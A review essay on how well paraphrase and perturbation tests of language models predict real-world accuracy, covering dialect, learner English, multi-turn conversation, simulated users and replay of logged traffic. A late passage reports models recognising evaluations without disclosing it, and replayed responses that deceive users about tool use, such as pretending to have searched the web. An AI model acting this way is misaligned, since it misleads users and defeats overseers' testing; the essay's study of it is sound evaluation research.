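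### Are paraphrases a lower bound on real variability?

In their earlier study, Faghih and colleagues call their paraphrases a "conservative lower bound" on real linguistic variability. They argue that models that are unstable on clean, checked rewordings are likely to be at least as unstable on real queries, which are more varied and noisier. They don't test this on text from users.

If every paraphrase in a test is one that users might write, adding the other wordings they use can increase but not reduce the number of questions with at least one failure. But adding them could raise or lower how often users get different results, because that depends on how common each wording is.

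Suppose 80% of people ask a question in the same way, and the model always answers that wording correctly. The rest use many rarer wordings, and the model answers 70% of those correctly. Users see 94% accuracy, and for two random users, one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one about 11% of the time. A test that gives equal weight to the common wording and nine rare ones would show about 73% accuracy and a disagreement rate of about 39%. The overlap filter that Faghih and colleagues use could similarly make a test underweight common wordings, since it discards rewordings that share most of their words with the original, and some of those may be very common.

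Faulty rewordings can also make a test harsher than real use. Rewording can even raise accuracy. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 3.2 points higher across the paraphrases than on the original wording. Typos, dialect and second-language English do lower accuracy in most experiments, so Faghih and colleagues may well be right about many applications, but testing their prediction would require a comparison with users' own wordings.

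### AUGMENT takes its rules from linguistics

*Say It Another Way*, which its researchers presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, introduces a method called AUGMENT for making paraphrases that reflect how people write. Ideally, the rules would come from users' own text. Because privacy limits access to such text, the researchers took them from published studies of language instead. There are five:

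- replace prepositions
- replace words with synonyms
- switch between active and passive voice
- make the style more formal
- rewrite the text in African American English

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote up to five candidates for each sentence and rule. A candidate had to pass three automatic checks. The first tested for the requested change and, for some rules, for unwanted ones. The second required an embedding similarity of at least 0.75. The third tested realism using perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, and rejected candidates with more than 2.5 times the original's perplexity. If no candidate passed, the original sentence stayed in the test.

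To set these thresholds, three annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases. The filters' decisions matched the annotators' judgments well for formal style (an F1 score of 91 out of 100, which penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections) but poorly for changes of voice (54). The annotators had accepted only 43% of the voice changes that passed the filters.

The researchers then tested nine models with up to 12 billion parameters on MMLU and on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Average accuracy changed little, but individual rules had larger effects. For Gemma3-12B, changing the voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on BBQ's disability questions and raised it by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU's abstract algebra questions by nearly 12%.

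These results support testing each kind of change separately. But the most striking results come from the rule with the least reliable filter. Abstract algebra also has only 100 questions, so a 12% fall there is a small number of answers. The researchers' significance tests mostly showed no consistent direction in the MMLU changes.

AUGMENT also doesn't solve the weighting problem, because its rules don't indicate how often people write in each way. One of its example rewordings is "The book is upon the table beside the window", which is grammatical, but few people would type it. For comparison, the researchers asked the same two models for paraphrases without any rules, and their filters classified most of the results as synonym changes or formal style. The filters for those two categories also wrongly accept the most paraphrases, so the true proportion is uncertain.

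The realism check can also reject authentic dialect, because a language model assigns high perplexity to text unlike its training data. This check reduced agreement with the annotators on African American English more than any other, and the researchers suspect a bias in the model that computes perplexity. None of the annotators had formal expertise in the dialect, so their judgements are a weak standard too. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that rewriting questions in dialect raised their perplexity substantially. The increase was largest for Singaporean English, which also had the largest losses in accuracy. A perplexity filter would therefore tend to remove the wordings on which models do worst.

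### Edits and misspellings that people made

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, took their variations from real Wikipedia edits instead of generating them. They used reading-comprehension benchmarks that ask questions about Wikipedia passages, and searched each article's revision history for edits to those passages. They replaced the original passage with the edited one and kept the question only if the accepted answers still appeared in the text.

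BERT and 15 related models scored only slightly lower on edited SQuAD passages. The largest fall was 3.06% of the original score, on questions that the passage could answer. Editors were mostly correcting or expanding the text, and some edits changed a model's answer from wrong to right. The location of an edit mattered more than its type. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where every model stayed right, compared with 34.5% of cases where at least one model went from right to wrong.

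Wu and colleagues report that large language models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, also make errors on these edited passages. However, two of their test sets contain only cases that had already misled the older models. The edits in those sets are natural, but selecting them because they caused failures makes the test partly adversarial. The edits also change encyclopedia passages, not users' questions, so they better represent variation in the web pages a search tool reads than variation in how people ask for something.

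The misspellings that attacks generate often do not appear in what people write. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from online posts and also checked whether misspellings from existing attacks occur in real comments. For offensive words, 51.6% of the misspellings from TextBugger, an attack meant to imitate human typos, appeared on Reddit, but only 7.1% appeared in 34 million news comments. For DeepWordBug, another attack, 0% appeared on Reddit and 0.27% in the news comments.

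These numbers are for words that people often disguise on purpose, so they are weak evidence about accidental typos. Le and colleagues also used their collection for attacks, choosing whichever human-written spelling harmed the model's performance most.

### Who gets worse answers?

An average over all users can hide much lower accuracy for one group. If a model is right 90% of the time for nine tenths of users and 70% of the time for the rest, the average is 88%, close to the 90% that most users get.

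**Dialect.** *Analyzing Dialectical Biases* reports that accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on BoolQ and 7 to 20 on MMLU for questions in Singaporean and African American English, the two worst-affected dialects. These figures exaggerate the loss because they cover only questions that the models answered correctly in standard English. The same restriction exaggerated the loss when Gupta and colleagues shuffled MMLU's options.

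*Lost in the Request* (2026) found that dialect also lowered the performance of email agents on all three of its benchmarks, and that the loss persisted when the agent had retrieved the right evidence. The researchers inserted dialect features wherever the grammar allowed, which they describe as a deliberate worst case. Real speakers use these features only some of the time. Even so, models consistently did worse with Indian English than with American English on a benchmark that includes naturally occurring dialogues in both, cited in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026).

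**Second-language English.** In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions to imitate beginning English learners with eight different first languages, and also added typos at three levels. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU, giving the range across first languages and using the most severe level of typos.

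| Model | Standard English | Typos only | Second-language English only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 68.8–73.7 | 64.1–68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 65.8–69.6 | 61.9–64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 62.6 | 55.3–58.8 | 49.5–52.7 |

Every model scored highest on the imitation of French speakers and at or near its lowest on those of Arabic and Spanish speakers. GPT-5.2's loss of 12 to 17 points would be serious if it reflected real use, but the loss in real use is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues imitated only the lowest level of proficiency, and few beginners would write a university-level exam question in English. Some of the loss probably comes from the texts themselves, because simplifying such a question can remove a term that the answer depends on, and the losses are similar across models, as they were with Kostić and colleagues' synonyms.

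Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, started from real requests instead. They took writing tasks that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and used Qwen3-32B to translate them into English at controlled levels of proficiency, from 1 to 4, on five aspects of writing. They then tested 34 open models on 5,000 of the translations. A model judge, given an accurate translation of what the user had wanted, scored the responses from 1 to 5.

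Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request went with a response that was 0.04 to 0.14 points better. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting) had the largest effects. The effect of content is hard to interpret because the instructions for the lowest level call for vague or off-topic ideas, which changes the request itself. Mechanics doesn't have this problem. Grammar had a smaller effect in the main analysis, and in a second analysis of closely matched requests, better grammar went with slightly worse responses.

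In medicine, doctors can check whether a change of style should matter. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the description more colourful or more uncertain. Five models and a group of physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The study took the majority view of three physicians on the original version as the right answer.

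GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the originals, slightly more often than the physicians at 90.5%. When the tone was colourful, its accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. Only two of the four datasets had changes of tone, so these drops may partly reflect a different mix of cases.

A second comparison avoids this problem by matching each altered case with its own original. It also keeps only cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same, which removes many rewrites that changed the medical facts. Averaged over all four changes, the models still lost between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B), and GPT-4o lost 3.6. The models tended to recommend unnecessary care, often more so after the changes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when gender or style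 changed. A model wrote the altered messages in this case too, so the results show that tone can affect advice, but not how many patients write in such a tone.

### Taking wordings from logged conversations

Logs contain what people typed, including the fragments and misspellings that generated sets lack. But people put names, illnesses and details of their work into their requests, so companies can't simply publish the logs. Removing the private details also changes the wording, and it may remove a long personal explanation that was causing the model's errors.

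The public collections come from self-selected users. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and ShareLM gathers chats that people contribute. These users may not resemble a hospital's patients or a bank's customers.

Researchers then filter the logs further. Before making their translations, Zhou and colleagues removed the shortest and longest 5% of requests, then kept a random 30% of those under 30 tokens. If half of the remaining requests had been that short, this would have reduced their share to 23%. Liu and colleagues compared real and simulated users, and kept only conversations in which the user took at least four turns over a single task. Both choices suit the studies' aims, but neither dataset could be used to weight a test of short factual questions.

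Even a complete log rarely contains the same question from many people, so testers can't get $D_q$ from it for most questions. Logs also have no answer key. Paying people to write their own versions of a benchmark question solves both problems and most of the privacy problem, but the result depends on whom the tester recruits. In *Lost in Simulation*, human participants asked questions in 9.8% of their turns overall, compared with 4.3% for Nigerian participants.

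A developer with access to an application's logs could use them to set the weights and still test on questions with known answers:

1. Draw a random sample of users' first messages, without filtering by length or language.
2. Sort them into styles, with a separate category for messages unlike anything in the test.
3. Write or collect wordings of the test questions in each style, and check that they keep their meaning.
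4. Report the accuracy for each style, and combine the results with the formula at the start of this section.

Only the shares have to leave the company, which reduces the risk to privacy. The method assumes that the mix of styles is the same for every question. If people type fragments mainly when they want a simple fact, applying the overall share of fragments to difficult questions would give the wrong average. The developer can reduce this error by calculating the shares separately for each type of request. The messages in the separate category have no accuracy estimate, so the larger their share, the wider the range of possible results.

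## What changes in deployment that these perturbations hold fixed?

Weighting the styles of wording corrects for how people phrase a benchmark's questions, but it leaves the questions themselves alone. A model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_{q} P(q)\,A_q,$$

where $P(q)$ is the share of requests that ask question $q$ and $A_q$ is the chance of a right answer to it. Rewording, shuffling and resampling improve the estimate of $A_q$ for questions in the benchmark. They give no estimate for a question that the benchmark lacks, because a change that preserves a question's meaning can't turn it into a different question.

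Suppose a science benchmark represents 70% of what students ask a homework assistant, and the model gets 95% of that part right in any wording. The other 30% are requests such as finding the mistake in a lab report, and the model gets 60% of those right. Its accuracy across all requests is 84.5%, but a tester who paraphrases the benchmark questions will still measure 95%.

### A precedent from image recognition

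Researchers have compared artificial and natural changes most thoroughly with images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers sorted photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. Some conditions altered the photographs artificially, with noise, blur, simulated weather or adversarial attacks. Others used unaltered photographs from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a second test set that researchers collected to reproduce ImageNet's.

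Classifiers that did better on the original photographs also did better on the new ones, so a high score on the new ones isn't by itself a sign of robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 ordinary classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the originals. They define the *effective robustness* of a classifier $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

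its accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy that the curve predicts. If classifiers that score 80% on the originals typically score 68% on the new set, one that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Robustness to artificial changes hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for robustness to noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 for robustness to attacks. Ordinary classifiers' accuracy on the original ImageNet photographs predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

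The correlations were low partly because few classifiers had any effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict, and even the standouts among the accurate ones had only 1 to 2 points. The averages also hide some differences. Robustness to blur or changes in brightness was more closely related to performance on new photographs, although training on such images didn't produce much effective robustness there. Classifiers trained to resist attacks did better than expected on near-identical video frames, by 6.7 points on one dataset. But for one common design, the classifier with this training was still 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same classifier without it.

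These figures can't be carried over to language models, because pixel noise is different from paraphrasing. But Taori and colleagues cite an earlier language study, by Belinkov and Bisk, that found limited transfer between artificial and natural changes to single words. That result is a reason to test directly whether robustness to perturbations extends to new requests, instead of assuming it does. ImageNetV2 was also a mild test, since its photographs belong to the same categories as the originals, while deployment can bring new tasks as well.

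### Requests that arrive in pieces

A benchmark question contains everything the model needs, while people often start with part of a request and add the rest later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when this happens by cutting 600 benchmark tasks into pieces. One task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The first piece is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later pieces give the numbers.

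Laban and Hayashi gave 15 models every task in three forms: the original text, a list of all its pieces in one message, and one piece per message. In the third form, GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. They tested each model ten times on each form of each task. The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Original text | Pieces in one message | One piece per message |
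|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column shows results from a rewording test of the kind that evaluators already run. Across all 15 models, scores on the list averaged 95.1% of those on the original text. When the models received the same pieces one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39%, a drop that rewording the tasks alone would not have revealed.

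Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers. The drop in performance is larger than it first appears, because the models had several chances to answer and a conversation ended as soon as any attempt was right. Laban and Hayashi also split 31 of the tasks into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Splitting a task across just two messages was enough to lower performance.

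They attribute most of the loss to unreliability, which they define as the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores over the ten runs. This gap rose by 112%, while the 90th percentile fell by only 16%. This shows that models often succeeded and failed on the same task, but the measure exaggerates the contrast between the two changes. On a task scored right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two to eight of the ten runs gets a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so a fall from eight successes to two would change neither percentile.

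Testers can also learn less from resampling in conversations. When GPT-4o received the original text, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 reduced its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversations, the same change reduced it only from 41.0 to 31.8, and about 30 points remained when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0.

The simulated conversations are atypical. Laban and Hayashi argue that losses in real conversations are probably larger, because their simulated user always supplied every piece in the end. However, a real person can object to a wrong answer, while the simulated user could only reveal the next piece. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the cause, attributing the losses to a gap between what the user means and what the model understands rather than to a lack of capability. That affects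 the remedy more than the measurement, since the user gets a wrong answer either way.

Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average fall of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of these models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Losses were smaller for questions with short factual answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models with access to a search tool on 750 questions that require combining several facts. Scores measured word overlap with the right answer, and fell by an average of 5.1 points out of 100, or 11.7%, when the question came in pieces. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model on whole questions, lost 5.4. The table separates the loss from rewording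 the question as a list of pieces from the loss from spreading that list over several messages.

| Search method | Lost through rewording | Lost through spreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (compares embeddings) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG (extracts names, then searches a graph) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Averaged over all seven search methods, rewording accounts for the entire loss, and spreading the pieces over several messages recovers about half a point. But the extra messages also gave the system several searches and several attempts at an answer, of which only the best counted. When the search found all the necessary passages in both forms, the models still scored 11.6 points lower in conversation. For systems with a search tool, a rewording test therefore detects much of the problem, but only if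 the tester runs the whole system and not the model alone.

Models' performance declines similarly on follow-up questions from real patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a model judge gave GPT-5 an average of 75.2 out of 100 for its answers to patients' first questions and 59.0 for the next ones. GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-up questions may be harder, though, so the conversation itself may have caused only part of the fall.

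### What people leave out and what they take away

In all of these tests, a program reads the model's answer, but in use, a person has to describe the problem, read the reply and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this whole process in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms, decided what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

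On their own, given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants who used a model named one in their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

The first drop came partly from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The second drop came after the model had given a relevant answer. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance.

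Part of the gap between models and people comes from the scoring, because a single match counted as correct and a longer list is more likely to contain one. The decision about care doesn't have this problem, and the gap there was smaller. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, while participants who used them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The models date from 2024, and participants were imagining symptoms, not feeling them. Newer models may ask better questions, but their higher benchmark scores don't show whether they do.

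A rewording test could have caught one of the failures. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But faithfully paraphrasing a complete scenario doesn't test what happens when a user leaves out an important symptom, or whether the user understands the reply. Scores on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, matched to the scenarios by condition, didn't predict the participants' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants who used it scored below 20%.

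Bean and colleagues found that simulated users were a poor substitute for the people missing from these tests. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and its success on a scenario was unrelated to theirs. Its results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, its choice of care was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten.

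Tests of customer-service agents support the same conclusion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably than the people did. *Lost in Simulation* found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulation underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so testers can't correct the error by subtracting a constant.

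### Agents in changing surroundings

An agent's result depends on its tools and data as well as on the request. Rabanser and colleagues, whose study of agent reliability found varying sensitivity to reworded instructions, also renamed tool parameters and changed the formats of dates and of the data that tools returned. Most models did almost as well as before, but the researchers warn that these changes cover only a subset of those that agents meet in practice.

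These perturbations also preserve meaning, as a paraphrase does, since a date in another format is still the same date. Real updates can change what the agent should do. If a shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, an agent that still approves a refund on day 45 makes a mistake that testing with renamed fields would not reveal. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for this reason, because an agent's performance can decline even if the agent stays the same.

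Some failures also do more harm than others, which a count of right and wrong results doesn't measure. Rabanser and colleagues had a model judge check the customer-service agents for broken rules and grade each violation by severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Serious violations were rare, and the newest models broke the fewest rules. The researchers leave this measure out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. The acceptable failure rate also depends on supervision. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on a tenth of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but the same rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

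### How much can a test without failures rule out?

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A test of 300 questions with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent requests without a failure.

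Paraphrases look like a cheap way to reach such numbers, but results on the same question aren't independent. With $n$ questions, $m$ wordings of each and a correlation of $r$ between results on the same question, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

For 300 questions with ten wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 3,000/5.5, or about 545.

| Test | Responses | Effective sample | Failure rate that a clean result rules out |
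|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, 1 wording | 300 | 300 | Above 1.0% |
| 300 questions, 10 wordings | 3,000 | 545 | Above 0.55% |
| 300 questions, 100 wordings | 30,000 | 594 | Above 0.51% |
| 3,000 questions, 1 wording | 3,000 | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

The effective sample from 300 questions can't exceed $300/0.5$, or 600, however many wordings the tester adds. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is an approximation here, and slightly conservative when failures are rare. The tester also has to take the correlation from an earlier test, because it can't be estimated from results without any failures.

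A bound of 0.55% is weak for a widely used system, since it allows 5,500 failures in a million requests a day. It also assumes that the scoring catches every failure, and if a judge misses half of them, the bound doubles. Most importantly, it applies only to requests drawn from the same source as the 300 questions. If the benchmark contains no requests of the kind that fail, a clean result does not limit how often those requests fail.

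### Tests that start from real use

Replaying past traffic avoids most of these gaps, because the requests come from users. It also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. It relied largely on cues such as exam-style questions, and rewording a benchmark item leaves those cues in place. Models don't always reveal that they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

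Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, replayed ChatGPT conversations as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a model judge label the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and search for new kinds.
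4. Use the frequency of each kind as a forecast, then measure it again in real traffic after release.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Thirteen kinds of misbehaviour changed in frequency by at least half. Replay correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall for 12 of them, while a set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, was correct for seven. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

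That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as replay. Replay was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, but nobody knows before a release which kinds those will be.

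The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

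Copying the live system is hardest for agents, because their tools read and change files and databases. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses for coding tasks. At first, a judge comparing a real record with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. Giving the model the original record, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses raised this to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

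Replay has blind spots of its own:

- **Conversation.** The earlier messages are replies to the old model. If the new model would have asked a question at the start, the replay never shows how the user would have answered.
- **Coverage.** The ChatGPT replays left out business customers, file attachments and users who don't share their data. A more capable model may also attract requests that nobody sent to the old one.
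- **Correctness.** A judge can label misbehaviour, but past requests don't come with an answer key, so these results don't show how often ordinary answers were wrong.
- **Rare failures.** A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, one such dataset, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that people who volunteered their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that the way people use AI has changed since those chats were collected.

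A staged release, which gives the new model to a small share of users first, tests it on current requests with live tools and real people. If an application receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new model, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day. Someone still has to notice the failure, and it affects a real user. The developer has to choose the users at random rather than rely on volunteers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to full use, as aviation regulators do before certifying a system. They don't test how well pilot results predict performance in full use.

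Monitoring has to continue after the full release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because developers kept adjusting the model's instructions. Conversation logs also end before the outcome. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models' messages mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations, but those messages alone wouldn't have shown that about two thirds of the participants then failed to name one. A shop can check later whether staff had to reverse a refund, but the developer of a medical chatbot would have to ask users what they did next.
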